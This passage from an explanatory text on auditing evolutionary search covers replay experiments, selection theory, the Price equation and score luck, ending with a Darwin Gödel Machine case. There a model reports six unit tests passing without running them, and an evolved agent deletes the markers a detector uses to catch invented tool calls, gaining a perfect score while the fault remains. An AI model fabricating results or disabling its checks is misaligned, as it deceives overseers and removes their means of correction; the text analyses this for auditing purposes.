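The team then ran weight sweeps, varying one weight over a range of values and redrawing the image each time. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Most sweeps of the trained skull network distort the picture and break its symmetry. In the trained apple network, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem.

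Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, such as by drawing the two sides of the skull separately. "Entangled" means things that should be independent, such as the apple's size and its stem, affect each other. The opposite, and the ideal, is a *unified factored representation*, which handles each concept once and keeps independent concepts separate.

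The trained network could be well organised along combinations of units rather than single ones, so the team looked for such combinations with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. They found only slightly more order. They also changed weights in random combinations and got much the same results as before. Networks with ReLUs, a more common type of unit, were disorganised too.

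The evidence is still limited because it covers only three images and the team judged the organisation mostly by eye. They chose the published sweeps to show both kinds of network at their best while remaining representative, and they released all the others so that readers can check. Even after the matching, the evolved network lacks most of the possible connections between layers, while SGD could use all of them. A trained network with equally few connections would have been a useful control.

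People's choices may explain a good part of the result. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated images, so a network whose mutations produced recognisable variations had a better chance of leaving descendants. A weight sweep tests almost the same property. SGD did not select for that property, and neither does an evaluator that scores a robot only on the distance it covers. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that supports this explanation. When NEAT evolved networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing along the way, the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured entangled representations from evolutionary algorithms that pursue a single fixed objective. Most of the searches an auditor meets are of this kind.

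*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, a follow-up from October 2025, restates the hypothesis in causal terms, saying that two networks can look identical to an observer and still respond differently to an intervention. Comparing the two skull networks' outputs on every input would not distinguish them, but changing a single weight can.

### How readable evolved networks are

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues recommend evolved networks as models for neuroscience partly because researchers can inspect them in detail. Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, accepts that this line of research still faces difficult conceptual and technical problems. Both positions are reasonable, because some evolved networks are harder to interpret than others.

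Smaller networks are easier to interpret. On an easier version of the pole-balancing task, NEAT's solutions had at most 4 hidden units, while methods with fixed wiring used 10. If connections are dated, an auditor can also reconstruct the likely order in which the network grew and start with a simpler ancestor.

Even a small network can be hard to interpret, as Beer's 14-unit network shows. With feedback between units, the same sensor reading can have different effects depending on what happened before, and for some object positions Beer's network could settle into more than one state. Reuse makes the skull network's picture easier to understand, because one set of units serves both sides, but in a controller it can be an obstacle. A shared unit may take part in several behaviours, and a lesion will disrupt them all, as with the general-purpose transistors in the Atari processor. When the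 environment is part of the mechanism, even a perfect wiring diagram doesn't explain the behaviour.

The Picbreeder networks avoid most of these problems because they have no feedback and no body, and an auditor can view every possible input at once. They are therefore weak evidence that an evolved robot controller will be readable.

Explaining how a network works is also different from explaining how it evolved. Beer's analysis explains well how his agent tells circles from diamonds, but not when scanning appeared or why agents that scanned left more descendants. The evaluator measured only the horizontal distance between agent and object at the end of the fall. Scanning may have begun as a side effect of slow units that overshot the centre, and only later become useful for telling shapes apart. An auditor could check this by testing saved ancestors, but innovation numbers would not have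 helped, because all the connections were there from the start.

We have both kinds of evidence for the skull. The weight sweeps show that its two sides now share circuitry. The lineage shows that symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, which explains why later features could build on it. The lineage doesn't show whether the visitor who selected that early image liked it for its symmetry.

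## Re-running evolution from saved ancestors

In the lineage of the Picbreeder skull, symmetry appeared long before the face, but the lineage can't show whether the face depended on it. Visitors might have bred a skull from a lopsided ancestor too. A run happens only once, and every agent on the champion's lineage came before the champion whether or not it helped. To find out whether an ancestor mattered, an auditor has to estimate how often the trait evolves from that ancestor and from earlier ones. A replay experiment does this by restarting evolution many times from saved states and counting how often the trait evolves.

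*Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) distinguishes actualizing events, which produce a trait, from potentiating events, which make the trait more likely to evolve later. The pivotal mutation that produced EQU in Avida was an actualizing event. The paper defines the *potentiation* at a given point as the share of replays from that point that evolve the trait.

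### The citrate-using bacteria

The best-known replays used the bacterium *E. coli*. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations in a medium that contains glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which *E. coli* can't normally use when oxygen is present. No population evolved the ability to use citrate until around generation 31,000, when citrate users appeared in one of the twelve and that population grew several-fold.

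Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) considered two explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*. The ability might have required an extremely rare mutation, or an ordinary one that could occur or take effect only after certain earlier mutations. Replays can distinguish between these explanations because a mutation that is merely rare should be equally likely from any starting point, as National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* explains. The laboratory froze samples throughout the experiment, so the team could revive bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again.

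Blount and colleagues found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Later clones produced them rarely, but significantly more often. The team concluded that at least one potentiating mutation had arisen by generation 20,000. The ancestor could still have produced citrate users at a rate of up to about one in 2.8 trillion cells, the 95% upper limit given that none were found.

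The earlier mutations had not raised the general mutation rate, but the replays also suggested that they might have made one particular mutation more frequent or changed its effect. A later genetic study, *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, reports that two late mutations are enough to let a rebuilt strain use citrate fully, but evolution apparently couldn't reach that pair without earlier mutations. Adding mutations to an ancestor therefore shows what they can do, but not how likely evolution was to produce them.

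Potentiation can also fall. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues found in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that the ability to use citrate would have raised fitness by 1.7% early in the experiment but lowered it by 5.4% in some intermediate clones. A citrate user that arose at that stage would probably have died out.

Some researchers dispute that the long wait was due to history, including Minnich and Hovde (2025) in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. Whether or not they are right, a replay estimates the chance of an outcome only under the conditions of that replay. The same ancestor could be a much better starting point in a different medium or with a different evaluator.

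### The procedure

For an evolved agent, a replay experiment has five steps:

1. Define the trait and write a test for it.
2. Save the whole population or archive at regular intervals during the run.
3. Choose several of these saved states and start many replicates from each, with new random seeds but otherwise the original settings.
4. Test every replicate for the trait and calculate the share that evolved it.
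5. Plot the shares in order of starting point, find the largest jump, and run more replays from points inside that interval.

Ferguson and Lalejini recommend ending every replay at the same total number of generations as the original run. If the original run lasted 500 generations, a replay from generation 100 runs for 400 more. They also advise choosing a rare outcome to study, because if all 50 runs from the seed evolve the trait, no later event can have made it much more likely.

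Suppose a trait appeared at generation 450 of an invented run, and the auditor starts 20 replays from each of four earlier points:

| Starting generation | Replays that evolved the trait | Potentiation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| 200 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| 300 | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| 400 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |

The data support a jump in potentiation between generations 200 and 300. The estimated increase is 45 points, with a 95% interval from 16 to 65, and Fisher's exact test gives $p = 0.006$. The other two differences could easily be due to chance. Between generations 300 and 400, for example, the change could be anywhere from a 24-point fall to a 33-point rise. The auditor would need about 1,500 replays from each point to reliably detect a true rise from 55% to 60%. Replays from generations 220, 240, 260 and 280 would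 be more useful, since a hundred generations may contain many mutations.

That potentiation rose at all is no discovery. The trait did evolve in the original run, so the curve has to reach 100% by the time it appears, and the useful information is when it rose and how suddenly. There is also a limit on how often large jumps can happen. Let $\pi(s_t)$ be the true potentiation of the state $s_t$ at generation $t$. Every replay from $s_t$ passes through some state at generation $t+1$, so

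$$\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t\big].$$

The current potentiation is the average of the next generation's potentiation over everything that could happen. If it is 1%, the next generation can raise it to 40% or more with a probability of at most 1/40. A large jump is therefore always unlikely. A helpful mutation that was almost certain to occur produces no jump, because replays started before it already include its effect.

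### Sudden jumps in digital organisms

In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) used replays to examine individual mutations in Avida. The organisms had to follow a path with left and right turns. Each turn came with a numerical cue, and the cues differed for every organism, so the best strategy was to learn their meaning during life. After about 3,600 generations, 16 of the 200 populations ended with organisms that could learn.

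The team replayed four of these lineages. They started 50 replays from every 50th step, up to step 1,000, and then 50 from every single step in the window with the largest increase. Each lineage had one step that raised potentiation by between 36 and 64 percentage points:

| Lineage | Step with the largest jump | Effect on fitness at the time | Step at which learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | None | 537 |
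| B | 104 | Beneficial | 195 |
| C | 279 | Harmful | 305 |
| D | 548 | None | 556 |

An auditor who looked for steps that raised fitness would have found only the one in lineage B. The largest jump, 64 points, came from the harmful mutation in lineage C. The mutant's parent could already learn in some trials, but its method worked only if the left cue was a smaller number than the right. The mutation replaced this comparison with a test for equality, which destroyed the partial ability. Six steps later, another mutation combined with the new test, and fitness rose far above its earlier level. Inspecting the mutant's closest relatives would have misled the auditor, because fewer of them could learn than before.

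Lineage A's potentiation passed 50% at step 432, fell to 20% by step 480 and then rose to 92% at step 484. The organisms had been storing the left cue without using it. Because storing it brought no benefit, selection didn't protect the code that did so, and later mutations broke that code. A coding agent could lose a half-finished tool in the same way.

Some of the smaller jumps may be noise. With 50 replays from each step and a potentiation near 50%, the difference between two neighbouring steps has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Ferguson and Ofria counted any increase of at least 25 points as potentiating. Chance alone would produce an increase that large about once in 160 comparisons, and their wider windows had 100 steps. The largest of many noisy differences is also likely to be an overestimate, so an auditor should repeat the replays for the parent and child on either side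 of the largest jump. The team also picked short lineages to save computing time, so the four they studied were not a random sample.

The potentiating event may not be on the champion's lineage. Ferguson and Lalejini evolved populations of 500 small programs that had to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only 3 of 1,000 populations found a perfect solution within 200 generations. They reran these three with their original random seeds, saved the whole population at every generation, and started 100 replays from each.

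In the first population, potentiation jumped from 1% to 40% between generations 38 and 39, but the best program's score stayed at 75%. A perfect solution appeared 36 generations later. The dominant lineage had no mutation at the time of the jump, so the cause was probably elsewhere in the population, perhaps in the selection of parents. In the second population, potentiation rose from 5% to 62% in one generation, and the dominant lineage gained two mutations at the same time.

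Ordinary replays can't separate those two mutations, because no historical program had only one of them. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest *engineered replays*, which start from a state that never existed or change the rules of the run. The auditor would build one program with only the first mutation and another with only the second, then compare replays from both with replays from the real parent and child.

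### Evolution without harmful mutations

Ten years earlier, Covert and colleagues had changed the rules for whole populations to find out if harmful mutations help evolution in the long run. Covert (2010), in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, his dissertation, describes an earlier version of the experiments. It used the same nine rewarded functions as the EQU experiment. Whenever an organism divided, the software measured the effect of any new mutation and disallowed it if it was harmful. Covert tried two methods:

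- **Reverting** restored the parent's version, as if the mutation had never happened. This reduces the total number of mutations.
- **Replacing** restored the parent's version and mutated it again until the result was acceptable. This keeps the number of mutations the same but makes the permitted kinds more common, including beneficial ones.

Some versions of each method allowed harmful mutations that reduced fitness by less than 1%. Each treatment had 50 populations, as did the control, which allowed all mutations. The control populations reached significantly higher fitness than those in every treatment without harmful mutations. The replacement result is the more convincing of the two, because those populations received extra beneficial mutations and still reached lower fitness than the control. Disallowing only lethal mutations made no significant difference, as expected, because organisms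 with lethal mutations leave no descendants.

To study individual harmful mutations, Covert followed each one along the lineage of the final dominant organism. For every descendant that carried the mutation, he built a copy with the mutation undone and compared their fitness. Just after the mutation arose, undoing it raised fitness. If undoing it lowered fitness in a later descendant, another mutation had since made it useful. In the control runs, every mutation that initially reduced fitness by more than 1% and was still present at the end had become beneficial.

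In one case, a mutation made an organism copy itself slightly faster, and selection spread the change to more than 10,000 organisms. But the faster copying code made EQU, which offered a much larger gain, difficult or perhaps impossible to evolve. A harmful mutation then replaced the improvement and slowed copying slightly, and EQU evolved soon afterwards.

Such steps were rare. In the published experiments, 50 populations each evolved for 45,000 generations. According to Covert, the team found only 36 harmful mutations that combined with a later one to make further beneficial mutations possible, and only 11 of these were necessary for the population's continued evolution. That averages about one necessary harmful mutation per population every 200,000 generations. At most 11 of the 50 populations can have had one, so either a minority of the populations produced much of the control group's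 advantage or the analysis missed some useful harmful mutations.

Covert and colleagues also found that a much higher or lower mutation rate reduced or eliminated the benefit, but sexual recombination did not. The result for low rates fits Barton and Zuidema's estimate. When Covert's team disallowed neutral mutations, pairs of harmful and compensating mutations made up for at least part of the loss.

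### Repeating an outcome without repeating its cause

Covert also reran evolution from the organism in the copying example. EQU evolved again by three paths, one of which required another harmful mutation. A simple count of successes would not distinguish these paths.

In the invented run of six coding agents, F repeats a command with a narrower search whenever the output cutter from D leaves its notice. Suppose 15 of 20 replays from D evolve narrower searches, compared with 5 of 20 from its parent, B. Something in D's mutation probably made the trait more likely. But some of the 15 new agents may narrow their searches in response to error messages rather than to the cutter's notice. To check, the auditor should remove the cutter from each of the 15 and test it again. If most of them still narrow their searches, they did not rely on the cutter. Replays from a version of B with only the cutter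 added would then show whether it had helped in some other way.

If no replay from D evolves narrower searches, that suggests low potentiation at D, but D's mutation may still have been necessary for F in the original run. A later, unlikely mutation may also have been necessary, and the replays may not have produced it.

### Cost, saved states and missing models

Replaying Ferguson and Lalejini's three populations took about 36,700 runs. If every run went to its full length, they totaled nearly five million generations, about 24 times the total for the original 1,000 runs. Replaying on this scale is practical for small programs but too expensive for most coding agents. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost the Darwin Gödel Machine's team about $350. Twenty replays from each of four points, with 40 new agents per replay, would produce 3,200 agents. If half of them worked well enough to take all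 60 tasks, the tests alone would cost more than half a million dollars.

Starting replays from a few widely spaced points saves money but can miss a short-lived rise in potentiation. Saving only one representative agent from each generation reduces storage, but Ferguson and Lalejini warn that this sampling biases the results. Some of Ferguson and Ofria's replays ended almost immediately because each began with a single organism, which could die before it reproduced.

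For a coding agent, the saved state has to include the code and the scores, child counts and records that influence the search. A replay that starts with only ancestor D tests what D would lead to, while a replay with the full archive tests what the search would have done next, which may not involve D. The auditor can rebuild the archive from a complete event log. Without one, someone has to save the full state during the run.

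A hosted model may also change or disappear. If the model that wrote the edits is no longer available, the auditor can use the same substitute for every replay and compare the starting points with one another. The results then describe how good each ancestor is as a starting point for the substitute, which may differ from how good it was for the original model. The auditor should include replays from the seed, because if the substitute evolves the trait from the seed in nearly every run, the replays can't show whether the intermediate ancestors mattered when the original model was writing the edits.

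The loss is worse if the missing model ran the agents themselves. The saved ancestors then behave differently, and their old scores no longer apply. Keeping a copy of an open-weight model avoids both problems. With a hosted model, the auditor has to run the replays while it is still available.

Replays are also of little use for a trait that never evolved. If no replay from any saved ancestor produces the trait, the auditor can't tell whether the population was getting closer to it.

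### What a single step can show

Repeating one step takes much less compute. Pelleriti and colleagues did this with EvoReplay by replaying prompts. The auditor can compare scores and also count how often the model proposes a similar edit.

If the auditor repeats the step from B to D 20 times and 14 of the new children have some form of output cutter, the 95% interval for the true share of such children is 48% to 85%. A cutter was therefore a likely result once the search had picked B, and B, the prompt and the model explain its presence in D better than luck does. If none of the 20 had a cutter, the true share could still be as high as 16%.

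A single-step replay can even limit what a full replay could find. If a kind of edit occurs with probability $q$, the average over possible next states implies that

$$\pi_{\text{after}} \le \frac{\pi_{\text{before}}}{q},$$

where $\pi_{\text{before}}$ is the potentiation once the search has picked the parent, and $\pi_{\text{after}}$ is the average potentiation after an edit of that kind. If $q$ is at least 48%, a cutter can at most roughly double the chance of a later trait. An edit that appears in one attempt out of 50 could multiply it by as much as 50. The auditor can therefore repeat every step on a short lineage cheaply and reserve the expensive replays for the steps that the model seldom repeats.

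## Judging why selection favoured a trait

Replays can show that an ancestor made a trait likely, but not why the agents with that trait did better than their rivals. An auditor may know when the output cutter arose, what it does in the champion and how often it evolves, and still not know why it spread. It may have spread because it shortened long outputs, but it may also have spread because it arrived with a better prompt or because the first agent that had it got a lucky score.

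### Selection for a trait and selection of a trait

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced the terms that separate these cases, and he defines them briefly in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *of* a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better than the alternatives in the population do.

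One version of his standard example is a toy filter with round holes. All the round marbles in the batch are red and all the square ones are other colours, so only red marbles fall through. There is selection of red marbles but selection only for roundness, because a round green marble would have passed and a square red one would not.

*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) defends the distinction against Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who argued that selection can't favour just one of two traits that always occur together. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and selection has no mind to prefer the pumping with. In their view, a claim of selection for pumping would therefore need laws about which traits selection favours, and no such laws exist because whether a trait helps depends too much on circumstances.

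Sober answers that "selection for" describes a causal relation, which biologists can test by experiment. For example, they could muffle a heart without stopping it from pumping. If two genes always occur together, biologists can delete one, then the other, then both. Sober also denies that dependence on circumstances rules out laws, since the gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else with mass.

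Sober's argument is more convincing, and his method suits evolved agents well because they are much easier to alter than animals. An audit must still take circumstances into account. The output cutter may do better than no cutter but worse than a summariser, so a claim that there was selection for it should name the alternatives it competed with and the evaluator in use at the time.

How the auditor separates two traits depends on why they occur together. If one mutation changed both the cutter and the system prompt, the auditor can remove either part and leave the other. This resembles genetic linkage, in which neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together, so a useless gene can spread along with a useful one. But a single part can also have two effects, as a gene does in pleiotropy. The cutter both shortens outputs and prints a notice, so deleting it removes both effects. To find out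 which effect mattered, the auditor has to suppress one and keep the other, as with the muffled heart.

Sober's definition of adaptation adds a condition about history. A trait is an adaptation for an effect only if it evolved in that lineage because there was selection for it, and that selection happened because the trait had that effect. The cutter is therefore not an adaptation for F's narrower searches, because they came later.

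### Explanations that fit too easily

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, warned biologists against assuming that selection built every trait for its present use. Their title refers to St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where the central dome rests on rounded arches. Any dome built this way has a tapering triangular space, called a spandrel, between each pair of neighbouring arches. Artists filled the spandrels at St Mark's with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the pictures.

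Evolved agents can have spandrels too. An agent that compares several attempts at a task has to store them, so it also ends up with a record of its mistakes. Even if a later version reads this record to avoid repeating them, selection may not have favoured storing attempts for that purpose.

Gould and Lewontin agreed that selection is the most important cause of evolution. They objected to biologists who accepted an explanation because it was plausible, and who replaced it with another of the same kind when it failed. One of their examples is David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy less each time, and by the end they hardly attacked their mates. Barash reasoned that a male has less to fear from a rival once the eggs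 are laid.

The males might also have learned that the dummy was harmless. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that Barash could have tested this by showing the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs appeared. Another team then repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found that the males never attacked their mates. That team kept Barash's explanation and suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer for eastern bluebirds.

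An auditor can easily do the same with an edit log. After finding that removing the cutter makes no difference on long file listings, the auditor might suggest that it must help with long error messages instead. The auditor should decide before each test which result would count against the explanation, and be willing to conclude that selection didn't favour the trait at all.

### What the Price equation can show

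A complete log lets the auditor measure selection of a trait exactly, with an equation that George Price derived around 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it as a comparison between parents and offspring. Let $z_i$ be the trait value of parent $i$, and let $w_i$ be its number of children divided by the average number. $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between the average trait value of its children and its own. The mean trait value then changes by

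$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{E}[w_i(z_i + \Delta z_i)] - \mathrm{E}[z_i] = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}[w_i\,\Delta z_i].$$

The second equality holds because the average of $w_i$ is 1. The covariance is the change due to selection, and the last term, called transmission, is the change due to differences between parents and their children.

Take an invented generation of four agents, where 1 means that an agent has the trait and 0 that it doesn't:

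| Agent | Output cutter | New prompt | Children | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Half of the parents have the cutter, so the mean starts at 0.5. If every child inherits its parent's traits, six of the eight children have it and the mean rises to 0.75. The covariance gives the same change:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) = \frac{0 + 0 + 1 + 2}{4} - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

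The transmission term is useful for coding agents, because a language model may add the same feature to many children. Suppose the model also gives a cutter to the single child of agent 1 and the single child of agent 2. All eight children then have a cutter, and the mean rises by 0.5. Selection still accounts for only 0.25 of that rise, and the model's edits account for the other 0.25. To separate the two, an auditor needs records of all the parents and children, including parents whose lines died out.

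The equation can't show whether the cutter or the new prompt caused the extra children. The prompt has the same pattern of zeros and ones as the cutter, so its covariance with fitness is also 0.25. Both covariances would be the same if the prompt caused the extra children and the cutter did nothing. The covariance measures selection of each trait, but it doesn't show which trait there was selection for.

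Gardner agrees that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing. Van Veelen and colleagues, whose criticism he discusses, compare it to a footballer's statement that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. He values the equation because it defines selection in general terms. The definition is useful to auditors, but it won't settle a dispute about causes.

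Reading the terms of the Price equation causally requires assumptions about what affects what, as Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* shows the problem with a diagram, $x \leftarrow u \rightarrow w$. A hidden factor $u$ affects both the trait $x$ and fitness $w$, so the two vary together even though changing $x$ would not change $w$. In the example, $u$ could be descent from an ancestor that acquired both the cutter and the prompt. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that Okasha and Otsuka ignore hidden common causes for simplicity. An auditor can't make that simplification, because hitchhiking is common among agents whose mutations change several things at once. But the auditor can often get around the problem by building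 an agent that has only one of the traits.

The result in the example could also be luck. If each of the eight children had a parent drawn at random from the four agents, agents 3 and 4 would together have at least six children about 14% of the time. Gardner notes that defining fitness as an expected value excludes chance effects, but a finished run shows only the actual numbers of children.

### How luck looks like merit

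Luck also enters through the evaluator, and the search makes its effect larger by looking for high scores. Suppose that 80 agents are equally able, that each solves 40% of tasks in the long run, and that each takes its own independent set of 60 tasks. A single score then has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is about

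$$0.40 + 2.43\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{60}} \approx 0.55.$$

The top score is therefore about 15 points too high, although the agent that earned it is no better than the others. An auditor who examined only this agent would find some difference between its code and its parent's, and might well think of a reason why that difference was worth 15 points.

In most searches, all the agents take the same tasks, which usually makes the gap smaller, because an unusually hard set lowers every agent's score and doesn't help any of them win. If each of these agents solves half of the tasks 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, luck in the individual runs gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of the 80 would score about 12 points above the average. If every task were either trivial or impossible for all the agents, they would get the same score, and luck could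 not produce a winner. That score could still be far from 40% if the set contained too many trivial tasks.

Scoring every agent on the same tasks can also hide luck. Agents that are equally able overall may have different strengths, and one of them may happen to suit the chosen 60. That agent will do well again if the auditor reruns it on the same tasks, so the error would only show up on new ones.

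A larger test can still carry over some of the first score's luck if it reuses the old tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the 200-task score of a promising agent included its first 60 tasks. If its score on those 60 was 15 points too high and its score on the other 140 was accurate, the combined score would be 4.5 points too high. The auditor can avoid this by using only the score on the 140 later tasks.

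Luck of this size can't explain most of the DGM champion's gain from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the seed and the champion with other models on 200 tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the seed solved 19.0% and the champion 59.5%. With o3-mini, the seed solved 23.0% and the champion 33.0%. On Polyglot, a second benchmark not used in that run, the seed solved 14.2% and the champion 28.9%.

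The evidence is weaker for the champion of a separate Polyglot run that used o3-mini. When each of two Claude models replaced o3-mini, that champion beat the seed by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the improvements carry over to other models, but differences this small could easily be noise. All these comparisons also test a whole champion, which may contain useless changes along with the useful ones.

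If a lucky score makes an agent a parent, the agent's traits pass to its children, and measuring the parent more accurately later won't undo that. The traits then spread even though selection favoured none of them.

### A test in four steps

An auditor who thinks that selection favoured a trait for a particular effect can test the claim against the main alternatives:

| Step | Expected result if the claim is true | Rival explanation that it excludes |
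|---|---|---|
| 1. Date the trait | It arose before the gain or together with it | The gain came first, and the trait found a use later |
| 2. Remove it from the agent in which it first appeared | The score falls | The trait hitchhiked with another change |
| 3. Stop rewarding the proposed effect | The trait's advantage disappears | The trait helped through some other effect |
| 4. Repeat the evolution independently | The trait and its advantage recur | One lucky run produced the association |

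In the invented run, D has the cutter and scored 26, while its parent B scored 17. The timing fits, so the claim passes step 1. But suppose D's mutation also rewrote the system prompt. The auditor builds the missing versions and finds that D scores 25 without the cutter, 18 without the new prompt and 17 without either. The new prompt accounts for nearly all of the gain, so the cutter was a hitchhiker.

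Running this test in D is important because F's summariser could hide an effect that the cutter had in D. Each version also needs many runs, because with only one pass through 100 tasks, the 8-point difference between 26 and 18 has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

Whether a lower score means fewer descendants depends on the rule for choosing parents, so the auditor has to consider both. Under DGM's rule, for example, a childless agent that solves 26% of tasks is about 2.3 times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 17%. A search that chose parents uniformly at random would give D no such advantage, however useful the cutter was.

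Suppose instead that D's score had fallen to 18 without the cutter, which supposedly helps by keeping long listings from filling the context window. For step 3, the auditor could use similar tasks that never produce long listings, and compare D with and without the cutter again. If D still does better with it, the cutter must help in some other way, perhaps by catching errors from commands that fail to start. Step 2 can't separate these effects, because removing the cutter removes both. The change to the evaluator should be as narrow as possible, since the new tasks may differ from the old ones in more than the length of their outputs.

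Lenski and colleagues nearly took this step when they found that most of the mutations that completed EQU would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded.

For step 4, the auditor starts new runs from the same seed agent. Suppose the cutter becomes common in 12 of 20 runs with normal tasks but in only 3 of 20 without long listings. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but it still has two possible causes. Selection may have favoured cutters only where they helped, or the language model may have proposed fewer of them because its input contained no failures caused by long listings. The auditor can check the second possibility by counting all proposed cutters, including rejected ones.

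A trait that depends on a rare mutation or on earlier changes may not recur, even if selection once favoured it. A failure at step 4 therefore weakens the claim less than a failure at step 2 or 3.

The result of step 4 also depends on how broadly the auditor defines the trait. Zhang and colleagues show two attempts by DGM to give an agent finer control over editing files. One agent could edit by line or by token, a short piece of text. The other, node 24 in the tree, could replace a passage only if that exact text occurred exactly once in the file. Zhang and colleagues report that such differences in implementation can greatly affect performance. "Finer editing" arose at least twice in DGM's experiments, but "replacing a unique passage" might not recur at all. Gould and Lewontin make a similar point about the human chin, which results from the interaction of two growing parts of the jaw.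 They argue that anyone who treats the chin as a single trait will explain its origin wrongly.

### The agent that removed the markers

An auditor can apply the test to a real case from DGM. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) was working with a very long text, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six unit tests had passed, although it had never run them. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the project, such an invented log became part of the model's context, and the model later treated it as evidence that its code had passed.

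Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for agents that avoid inventing tool use. The evaluator gave each agent three tasks, worth up to 2 points each, and averaged the results. An agent earned the first point if the log showed no invented tool use, and could then earn the second if the model used tools in all its calls. To detect invented tool use, the code wrote markers into the log whenever a tool ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The team instructed the agents not to change the markers, and hid the checking functions from them while they edited their code.

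Two agents stood out over 150 iterations. Node 96 scored 1.67. Its lineage first improved the records of tool use, then tried ways to deal with the inventions, such as deleting a claimed tool result from the text if the tool hadn't run. Node 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications, but it still had the problem. Its last modification deleted the lines that wrote the markers, and it stored the tool's name, input and result in a different format instead. Without markers in the log, the model probably had none to imitate, so the detector found nothing wrong.

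The lineage showed which edit removed the markers and how few steps had led to the perfect score. Sakana AI says this record let the team catch the problem quickly. But someone still had to read the code and know what the markers were for. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which sounds like ordinary tidying. Someone also had to notice that the model was still inventing results, because the score indicated the opposite. The team knew in advance that the marker lines had to stay, so a program could have flagged any edit to them, but it would not have caught a way around the detector that nobody had thought of.

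The claim that removing the markers led to the high score passes step 1, because the removal and the score both appeared in node 114. The published tree shows the parent's score only as a colour, so the exact size of the gain isn't clear.

Zhang and colleagues report no test for step 2. To run one, an auditor would put the marker lines back into node 114, leave its other changes alone and score it again on many tasks. The published edit removed the markers but also changed how the agent records the text that follows a tool call. Three tasks are also very few, since an agent with an even chance of a perfect result on each would get a perfect score one time in eight. The team argued that three were enough because a model that invents tool use on one task is likely to do so on others. This is reasonable if the problem depends almost entirely on the agent's code, but much less so if it also varies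 from one attempt to the next.

They also don't report a version of step 3 with a detector that doesn't use the markers. The sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents run, could keep its own list of the commands they execute, and the auditor could compare each claimed tool result with this list. If node 114 lost its lead with this detector, that would be good evidence that it had gained its score by defeating the original detector.

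Node 96 needs the same test. Deleting invented results from the text is a real improvement, because the model can no longer mistake them for evidence. But if the detector read the text after the deletion, the edit would also have removed what the detector was meant to find. Zhang and colleagues describe node 96 as a partial solution that did not exploit the score, and they may be right, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how much of the node's success came from the model inventing fewer results and how much came from deleting them afterwards.

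The evidence for step 4 consists of two remarks. Sakana AI says that DGM removed the markers "in some cases", and Zhang and colleagues say that agents exploited the score more often when they could see the checking functions. Neither reports counts or the number of independent runs. The second finding may also reflect mutation more than selection, because a model that can read the detector's code is more likely to propose an edit that defeats it.

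The evidence for what node 114 did is still strong, because the scoring method explains how removing the markers could raise the score, and the team saw that the problem remained. Whether selection favoured removing the markers depends on what happened to node 114 afterwards. Its high score raised its chance of becoming a parent, and a rule that picked the best scorer as champion would have chosen it over node 96. But if it had no descendants and was never deployed, its perfect score would show only that it succeeded on the test.

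### Traits that the evaluator never scored

Node 114 also changed what the search could select against. Once the markers were gone, its descendants could invent more tool results without losing points, just as if nobody had thought to measure this behaviour.

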